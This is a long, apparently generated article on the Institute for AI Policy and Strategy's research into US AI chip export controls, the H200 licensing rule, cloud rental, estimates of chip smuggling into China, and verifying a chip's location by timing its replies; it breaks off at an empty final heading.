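# IAPS research on AI chip export controls, smuggling and location verification

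## US export controls on AI chips and the IAPS compute team

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that works on AI policy and national security. Since 2023, its compute team has studied how AI chips reach China despite US export controls, the rules that ban or require a license for sales of listed goods to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. The team has estimated how many chips smugglers move, designed a method for checking a chip's location remotely, and written recommendations for Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the controls.

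An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200. It does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, and developers link thousands of chips together to train a large model. This computing power, or "compute", is easier for governments to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that someone has to manufacture, ship and install, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. On its *Compute Policy* page, IAPS compares compute to oil and steel in earlier periods, as a resource on which national strength depends.

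### The rules since 2022

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a license, which BIS would normally refuse, if the chip exceeded limits on both its processing performance and the speed of its links to other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links.

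BIS revised the rule in October 2023 and dropped the test of link speed. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the new limit of 4,800. A second measure, performance per unit of chip area, covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The revised rule also applied to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centers were.

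In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended export licensing to the whole world. Close allies could import freely, arms-embargoed countries remained barred, and most other countries faced a national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years. The framework also controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but most of the text remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

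The policy on China itself loosened in between. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. BIS turned this into a rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), that took effect on January 15, 2026. For eligible chips bound for China or Macau, the rule replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a model to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of its shipments to US customers for use in the United States. For every shipment, a US-headquartered laboratory with no stake in the deal must test samples on US soil.

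The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, is narrowly within them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data center chips exceed them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that only the H200 and the MI325X fall under both the rule and the 25 percent charge.

Oddly, the charge is an import tariff. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives a likely reason, which is that the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute that gives BIS its powers, forbids fees for export licenses. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the country, incur a 25 percent duty and pass the laboratory test before it can go to China.

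This rule appears to still be in force in December 2026. BIS issued another large rule on AI chips in November, but Morrison Foerster does not list the H200 policy among the changes. Trade under the earlier rule has stopped, however.

### How BIS enforces the controls

Most export control work starts with a license application, in which the exporter names the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on the application together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS officers can also carry out end-use checks by visiting the buyer before a license is granted or after the goods arrive, but in China these visits depend on the Chinese government's cooperation. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil penalties can reach roughly $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever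 is greater.

These tools are weak against diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. A license describes a chip's destination on the day of the sale, so the agency has to send someone to check where the chip is a year later. In 2023 BIS had one export control officer stationed in Southeast Asia, a region that investigators suspected many chips were passing through. CNAS's 2025 working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* notes that China's long record of smuggling US technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties.

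### IAPS and its compute team

IAPS grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in the effective altruism movement, and took its present name in 2023. Onni Aarne, who previously researched compute governance at Rethink Priorities, is the compute team's research lead and its specialist in location verification (confirming where a chip is without relying on its owner's word). Asher Brass and Aarne wrote the first location verification report. Erich Grunewald, a former programmer, has led much of the work on smuggling. IAPS also lists Diego Duchi, formerly head of AI policy at the British Treasury, as the team's associate director and Cassia King, who came from an office within BIS, as a senior researcher. Hamish Low and Dave Banerjee are researchers on the team.

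Several of the best-known papers are joint work. Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote with IAPS researchers for CNAS, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation joined Grunewald in calling for a larger BIS budget. The main publications, drawn from the lists kept by IAPS, are these:

- October 2023: *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, on possible routes and quantities, with six proposed countermeasures.
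- October 2023: *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a CNAS working paper led by Fist, with Grunewald as co-author.
- January 2024: *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, on security features that would let a chip itself support enforcement.
- 2024: *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne.
- 2024: *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, on high-end graphics cards sold to gamers. It works through three scenarios in which a buyer stockpiles such cards and asks what AI capabilities each would allow.
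- June 2025: *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the CNAS paper mentioned above, by Grunewald and Fist.
- January 2026: a memo on the H200 rule.
- 2026: *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, on checks that could be running within a year.
- 2026: two papers on rented compute, *Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework* and a brief on the Remote Access Security Act.
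- 2026: *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, which brings the proposals together.

The early reports are about smuggling, while several of the 2026 reports deal with compute that Chinese companies can obtain legally. The two main legal routes are licensed purchase and rental, and anti-smuggling work would not affect either. Washington moved in opposite directions on them in January 2026. The House of Representatives voted on January 12 to let BIS regulate rental, and the administration released the H200 rule on January 13. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the month as one of mixed signals about what the United States wants from its controls.

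### Licensed sales of the H200

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, subtitled "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement", argues that the conditions on security and end users are sound, but that BIS cannot find out whether anyone is complying with them.

An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or take manufacturing capacity away from US customers. Customers have a reason to complain if their orders are late, but foundries have no reason to report how they allocate capacity. To check the capacity claim, BIS would need the foundries' order books, which it does not have. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and customer screening, and must keep barred users such as the Chinese military from accessing the chips remotely. If it rents out the chips, it must also promise not to transfer model weights without permission. IAPS argues that BIS has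 almost no leverage once the chips are in China, because an H200 cannot be turned off remotely and a company that has bought several hundred thousand chips in one transaction may not care about losing the next license. The memo repeats a description of BIS enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel".

IAPS estimates that the 50 percent cap would at first allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents, and that the allowance would grow by about 150,000 a quarter before leveling off as US customers move to newer chips. It equates the initial amount to about two years of Chinese chip production. That comparison uses an estimate from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, which put Chinese production at between 227,400 and 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year (the H200 is a Hopper chip), so the true figure could be anywhere from one and a half to four years. The memo also warns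 that China would receive "millions" of chips, which is more than its own estimate of the initial cap. IAPS estimates that the 25 percent charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 a chip.

Sales have fallen far short of the cap. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been minimal. Caution at BIS does not seem to have been the cause, since Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, or around 80,000 chips at the price IAPS assumed. In November its interim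 chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. The Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and that some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

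The Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on US technology, has limited the flow of chips more than any condition in the rule has. The memo did not predict this. Its argument about enforcement has hardly been tested, though one part now looks weaker, because buyers who receive 10,000 chips at a time have a reason to stay eligible for more.

### Chips rented through the cloud

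A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them by renting time on chips in a data center in, say, Malaysia or the United States. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way is not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014.

Remote access to chips seemed a minor gap in the controls for some years. In *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a response to the October 2023 revision, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised against restricting US cloud companies. They thought few Chinese entities were seeking chips this way, at least while the performance gap between China and the rest of the world stayed small. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points to a much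 larger gap in 2026. It cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 percent. The figure comes from a single outside analysis, and IAPS treats it as a minimum in one place and as a hypothetical in another. Even a fraction of that amount would exceed the licensed H200 sales so far.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS clear authority over remote access. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026. Republican senators David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Coons back the Senate version, S. 3519, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee when IAPS wrote its brief in mid-2026.

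The two texts differ mainly in which cloud services they cover. The Senate bill covers only infrastructure as a service, in which a customer rents raw machines. IAPS objects that the same customer could train the same model on a platform service, in which the cloud company manages the machines and supplies the training tools. It proposes adding platform services and limiting the law to items on the Commerce Control List, the official catalogue of controlled goods. The House text seems broad enough to cover finished software used over the internet, which would include AI models themselves. The Commerce Department used powers that IAPS considers poorly suited to the purpose when it told the AI company Anthropic in 2026 that it needed a license to export two of its models. IAPS does not oppose giving BIS authority over access to models, but it wants Congress to set the limits explicitly.

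BIS issued a rule on November 19, 2026, before the Senate acted. The rule requires a license for AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

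IAPS had recommended a rule on cloud compute, but that does not show that it influenced this one. According to the BIS (2026) press release, which mentions no outside research, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work. The rule also does less than the bill would. It controls the chips and their use but not the rental service itself, and it targets data centers in third countries. It may well not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

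### The dispute over hardware controls

All of this work assumes that keeping chips from China is worthwhile. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment published by the British foreign policy institute in April, argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to hold back Chinese AI. Demand for chips is strong enough to make smuggling profitable, and new intermediaries keep appearing. Developers are also getting more out of each chip through better algorithms and model design. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its US rivals. The benefits of AI also increasingly go to whoever spreads it through the economy fastest, often with smaller models that do not need the best chips. Chatham House would keep export controls but add other measures, including limits on who can query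 powerful models and checks on who uses them through the cloud.

IAPS draws the opposite lesson from the smuggling, treating leakage as a result of weak enforcement that money and better verification could improve. In *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips*, IAPS calls on the government to prohibit remote access to controlled chips, prevent smuggling, limit H200 licenses and work with allies on tighter controls over chipmaking equipment. The two institutes largely agree, at least on remote access through the cloud.

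The point about algorithms is harder to answer, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Chatham House draws. A more efficient method helps a laboratory with many chips as well as one with few, so efficiency does not by itself cancel an advantage in hardware. Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited the computing resources of Chinese companies. The length of the resulting delay remains in dispute, as does whether it justifies the burden on US companies and on allies who must plan around shifting US policy. IAPS has not settled these questions either. Its "two years" figure measures a stock of chips, and nobody in this exchange has shown how many months of progress in AI models that stock represents.

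## How many chips are smuggled: estimates and evidence

Nvidia discloses its licensed sales to China, but smugglers don't disclose theirs, so every figure for smuggled chips is an estimate that researchers have pieced together from court filings, press interviews and online advertisements. The estimates also differ in whether they count chips or computing power and whether they cover one year or several, and the earliest includes a forecast that applies only under certain conditions.

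### The forecast of October 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year. They were 95 percent confident that the true number was between 25 and 5,000. They had little evidence. Reuters had found vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China who could supply small numbers of Nvidia A100s, and a video on a Chinese website showed someone with four H100s. A low number also made economic sense, because Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800, which performed almost as well as the banned versions.

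For 2025, Grunewald and Aird forecast 5,500 smuggled chips, with an interval of 150 to 200,000, if China-linked actors aimed for large-scale smuggling and nobody introduced new measures against it. They defined "China-linked" actors as people or groups with ties to the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, including those with only the state's tacit approval. Under these conditions, they saw about a one in five chance that more than 25,000 chips would get through, enough for at least one leading AI laboratory.

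The forecast drew on two scenarios. In the first, many shell companies in several countries place small orders with distributors, for an estimated 1,500 chips in 2025 (10 to 190,000). In the second, a few front companies run real but minimal cloud services, buy chips in bulk and send most of them to China, for an estimated 14,000 chips (900 to 210,000).

The cloud estimate is the product of four inputs. The last column of the table shows how much the estimate changes when one input is set to either end of its range and the other three stay at their central values.

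| Input | Central value | 95 percent interval | Resulting number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front companies operating at any time | 2 | 0.4 to 14 | 2,500 to 88,000 |
| Chips each one buys per year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 | 1,600 to 94,000 |
| Share sent on to China | 80% | 40% to 99% | 6,300 to 15,500 |
| Share that arrives | 98% | 88% to 99.9% | 11,300 to 12,800 |

The central values multiply to about 12,500 chips. The published estimate of 14,000 seems to differ only because of rounding, since the midpoints of the first two ranges on a logarithmic scale (about 2.4 companies and 7,700 chips) give roughly that number. The estimate depends most on the size of the orders, and almost as much on the number of front companies, but there was little evidence for either. For order size, Grunewald and Aird looked at what ByteDance and Alibaba had bought and assumed that a front company would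 buy less.

The shell company estimate is harder to reproduce. Its inputs are 21 distributors, a 1.7-fold increase in that number, a 60 percent chance that each distributor supplies shell companies, three shell companies per distributor, 100 chips a year per shell company, and the same 98 percent arrival rate. Multiplying these gives about 6,300 chips, four times the published 1,500, so the simulation presumably used at least one input differently than the text describes.

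Grunewald and Aird used judgment rather than a formula to get from the two scenarios to the final 5,500. They widened the range to allow for errors in their models, and they set the central figure well below the cloud scenario, partly from a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks. They did not expect cost to be much of an obstacle. They estimated that if smugglers only broke even, smuggling would add about 14 percent to the price of an H100 in the shell company scenario and under 2 percent in the cloud scenario.

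Later that month, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimated that thousands to tens of thousands of chips could be smuggled each year, but presented these numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. Fist and Grunewald wanted enforcement to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

### The estimate for 2024

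By June 2025, when Grunewald and Fist wrote a second working paper for CNAS, they believed that large-scale smuggling was under way. Two of their four arguments give reasons to expect smuggling but don't show how many chips were smuggled. The first is China's record of smuggling US technology, including for resale abroad. Shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022 despite sanctions. The second is that Chinese AI developers strongly prefer US chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China for which the training hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips. By 2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training as the best one Nvidia could legally sell in China.

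The other two lines of evidence concern the number of chips smuggled. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. One broker described an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, another deal was worth $103 million, and Singapore had charged three people in a case involving $390 million of servers. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual cards. On one of the sites, the listings that stated how much stock the seller had averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If all 132 listings matched these averages, the sellers would have nearly 100,000 chips in stock.

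That last number is uncertain because it extrapolates from the claims of a few sellers to all the others, and some listings were probably fake or offered counterfeit goods. It also leaves out the largest deals, which would never appear on a public marketplace. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

To estimate the total for 2024, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times and records the spread of results. They kept the two scenarios from 2023 but based the first on the number of sellers inside China instead of distributors abroad, with a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150 sellers. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers and contacted 25 of them directly. In the simulation, each seller moved an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The cloud scenario now had one to ten front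 companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending on 40 to 99 percent of them.

Grunewald and Fist estimated a 75 percent chance that only the seller scenario was happening, a 20 percent chance that both scenarios were, and a 5 percent chance that their whole framework was wrong. These probabilities led to an estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

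This result depends largely on the assumed monthly sales per seller. With 75 sellers, the low end of 17 chips a month gives about 15,000 chips a year, and the high end of 1,000 gives about 900,000. The low end is roughly the average that the two researchers found across press reports. They allowed for much higher volumes because some reported deals involved thousands of chips, although they acknowledged that journalists are more likely to hear about big deals. The assumption is defensible, but it makes the 140,000 figure depend heavily on a few large transactions. The paper states in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, and in another that this is more likely than not, which is the wording that better fits the simulation.

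Smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the training compute (90 percent interval 1 to 40 percent) and about 6 percent of the inference compute (1 to 30 percent) that China acquired in 2024. Inference means running finished models. The inference share is lower because of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and could legally sell there in 2024. Grunewald and Fist assumed that developers use the H20 far more efficiently for inference than the H100, so legal imports make up more of the inference total.

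### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

The research group Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute. H100-equivalents measure each chip's computing power relative to one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half and an older A100 as about a third.

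Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first method starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave lawful supply chains. Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to roughly 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undiscovered cases. This gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method starts with resale inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by sales per seller, much as Grunewald and Fist did. Its median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

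| Estimate | Period | Unit | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2023 | Chips | Hundreds | 25 to 5,000 (95%) |
| Grunewald and Aird, if China-linked actors aimed for scale and met no new countermeasures | 2025 | Chips | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 (95%) |
| Grunewald and Fist for CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Chips | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 (90%) |
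| Epoch AI | 2025 | Chips | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90%) |

The two medians are close for 2024, the only year both groups estimated, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from the CNAS paper, and both Grunewald and Fist commented on Epoch's draft. A third estimate, by an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, also started from the CNAS figure. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical seller sells, the error affects all three estimates.

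The diversion side is more independent, but it depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60). It took the median from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. Each detected chip represents ten smuggled chips if the detection rate is 10 percent, but only 1.25 if it is 80 percent. Epoch AI acknowledges that the available evidence is not enough to establish which of these rates is right.

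Two of the listed cases, those of Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged computing power. No court has tested the Megaspeed figure. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 50,000-chip gap in the records does not prove smuggling, so Epoch AI allowed for anywhere from zero to 50,000 chips having reached China.

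Some chips may also be counted twice. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of banned chips entered China in the months after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Many came in Super Micro servers, some of which could be the ones prosecutors later described.

### Prosecutions and press investigations

The largest prosecution became public in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun as the defendants. Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

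The value of the servers that reached China may be less than this sum. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly places only about $510 million of servers in China, all from a few weeks in April and May 2025. Prosecutors do say that most of the servers bought through the intermediary company went to China, so Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The defendants also allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, according to the Reuters report by Singh, Freifeld and Nellis.

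Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many chips reached China.

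Other cases are smaller. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, describes an alleged $300 million operation that ran through Malaysia and Singapore. The arrest came after Epoch AI had compiled its list, which is consistent with many cases still being undiscovered in April. In a March 2026 case, the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses three people of trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company for shipment through Thailand. Epoch AI excludes attempts that it knows failed, as a tally of smuggled chips should.

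Prosecutors describe similar methods across these cases: using companies that looked legitimate, routing shipments through Southeast Asia and applying false labels (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) recounts a CBS News investigation which found that US companies with Chinese owners had obtained Nvidia chips, and that some had then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. This does not show that the chips went to China, so including them in an estimate of smuggled chips would treat suspected smuggling as confirmed.

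### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia has denied that its chips were being diverted. In the replies to press reports that CNAS quotes, it says that its customers and partners follow all export controls and calls illicit trade "a burden on our business, not a benefit". In the CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist found it suspicious that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, far more than local demand could explain. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore for billing and that less than 2 percent of its revenue came from chips it shipped there. This explanation greatly weakens the argument, but the CNAS paper mentions it only in a note.

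Nvidia's general denial is harder to accept, especially since Sun's guilty plea. The company usually sells to server makers, whose products may pass through several distributors and resellers, so it often does not know where its chips end up. The order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, according to the broker who arranged the sale, but the chips still went from Malaysia to China. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to play down the problem, because evidence of widespread smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to the countries the chips pass through.

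### How the 2023 forecast fared

The forecast of 5,500 chips for 2025 was almost certainly far too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000 chips, about 50 times higher and above the top of the forecast's 95 percent interval. Epoch AI's range starts at 110,000, so the true number could still fall within the forecast's interval, but only near the upper end.

A much more cautious comparison, which counts only the $510 million of servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China, leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI equates the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case with about 80,000 chips, so $510 million would be around 16,000 chips. If the allegation is correct, one group moved about three times the forecast for the whole year in a matter of weeks.

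The forecast was too low even when its conditions are taken into account. Most of the smugglers in press reports are brokers and resellers working for profit, and it is unclear whether they count as China-linked actors under the 2023 definition. If they do not, smuggling exceeded the forecast without the deliberate effort that Grunewald and Aird thought it would need. The US government also did more than they had assumed, by prosecuting smugglers and tightening the rules. BIS banned the A800 and H800 later in October 2023 and restricted the H20 in April 2025, but these tighter rules gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to turn to smugglers.

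Grunewald and Aird were right about the direction of the trend, and they correctly expected much of the trade to run through Southeast Asia. They also expected cloud companies with bulk orders to move more chips than networks of small buyers. The largest cases so far fit that expectation better than they fit the 2025 paper, which puts 75 percent weight on small sellers alone, though large cases may be easier to detect. Their biggest error seems to have been order size. They assumed that a front company would buy about 8,000 chips a year, but the intermediary in the Super Micro case allegedly bought around 80,000 over roughly two years.

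## How a chip's location can be checked from a distance

To find out where an exported chip is, people usually have to trust paperwork or send an inspector. In the Super Micro case, smugglers allegedly prepared replicas for inspectors to find. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (April 2024), by Brass and Aarne, proposes a remote check in which a trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

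### Three ways to locate a chip

Brass and Aarne compared three families of method.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Resistance to false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The chip calculates its position from GPS signals and reports it | 3 to 100 meters | Low. One team of researchers faked the signals for about $200 |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports which cell towers, wifi routers or internet addresses are around it | 50 to 500 meters in most cities | Low. A similar demonstration cost less than $120 |
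| Signal delay | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 kilometers | Higher, because physics limits how fast a distant chip can reply |

GPS also works poorly inside data centers, where walls and metal racks block the signal. Military GPS is encrypted and harder to fake, but commercial users can't access it. Receivers that resist fake signals need extra hardware that would probably not fit on an AI chip.

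Brass and Aarne chose timing, the least precise method, because export controls mostly depend on which country a chip is in. The owner of a data center controls the signals and networks around a chip, and so can feed it false information about its location. The owner can also easily delay the chip's replies, but can do much less to speed them up. Timing the replies also needs no antenna, and the security hardware already in Nvidia's chips could probably support it after a firmware update.

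### From a delay to a distance

The check relies on landmark servers, trusted computers at known places that exchange timed signals with chips. It has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and confirms that the signature came from the right chip.
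4. The server halves the round-trip time and converts it into a maximum distance.

The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Without it, a smuggler could move the chip and leave another computer to answer in its place. Using a new number each time prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The formula is therefore:

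D = 200 × T

D is the maximum distance in kilometers and T is the one-way time in milliseconds. The real distance is almost always shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Brass and Aarne give the example of data that traveled 11,050 kilometers from Moscow to a server in New York, about 7,500 kilometers away in a straight line. In some places the detours make the result useless. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes 356 milliseconds on average, which gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometers, more than the distance between any two points on Earth.

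A later implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking about 20 measurements in a row and keeping the fastest, which congestion has affected least. It also warns that halving the round-trip time assumes the signal travels at the same speed in both directions. Unequal speeds affect estimates of where a chip is, but the maximum distance still holds because the signal has to go there and back.

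### A chip in Tokyo and a chip in Shanghai

Brass and Aarne illustrate the formula with the example of a Japanese company that buys a controlled chip. They use real delays between data centers and assume that the nearest landmark server is in Osaka.

If the chip is in central Tokyo, its signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka. Multiplying by 200 kilometers per millisecond gives a maximum distance of 933 kilometers. This narrowly rules out China, whose nearest territory, by the border with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 kilometers from Osaka. Part of North Korea is within range, but Brass and Aarne think its internet connections are too poor for such a fast reply.

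Now suppose the company resells the chip to a restricted buyer in Shanghai. The signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers from the server in Osaka. Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka, and the rest of the delay comes from the network. A circle with that 4,848-kilometer radius covers most of China, so the server cannot rule out that the chip is there. This gives BIS a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that anyone smuggled the chip.

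### Security against false alarms

Radio and laser signals travel faster through air or space than light does through fiber, at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler with such a link could in principle make a chip seem closer than it is. A cautious regulator might prevent this by replacing 200 with 300 in the formula.

The Tokyo chip would fail this stricter test. Its maximum distance from Osaka grows to about 1,400 kilometers, far enough to reach Shanghai and part of northeastern China. To show that it is outside China, a chip has to reply to the Osaka server within about 4.8 milliseconds one way under the fiber formula, but within 3.2 milliseconds under the vacuum formula. Brass and Aarne concluded from some experiments with real delays that the stricter formula might raise false alarms in more than half of cases. They would start with the speed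 of light in fiber and switch only if faster links became a serious problem. A landmark server in Tokyo would also let the chip pass, because the chip could reply to it much sooner.

A regulator could also use a less cautious formula. In the implementation outline, landmark servers first measure the delays between one another, then fit a curve that covers about 95 percent of the observations and shows how far away a computer with a given delay is likely to be. This gives smaller and more useful circles, because ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light in fiber. But it also makes private fiber links a bigger threat. A private link avoids congestion and detours, so a distant chip could reply as fast as a nearby one on the ordinary internet. Under D = 200 × T, the same link could not bring the calculated maximum distance below the real one.

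Variation in legitimate reply times creates a similar weakness. If a chip in its declared location sometimes takes a few milliseconds longer to reply, the regulator has to allow for the delay, and a smuggler can use that allowance to move a chip another 100 kilometers away for each millisecond added to the round trip. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the variation by building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that replies bypass the owner's computers. In the paper's simulations, the spread in round-trip times fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply relayed over fiber from 300 kilometers away. With standard 5G settings, the relay had to be 2,000 kilometers away for every reply to be rejected. However, the simulated cell had no other traffic, and the design requires new hardware, so it could not help with chips already sold.

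### Ruling out a country or finding a chip

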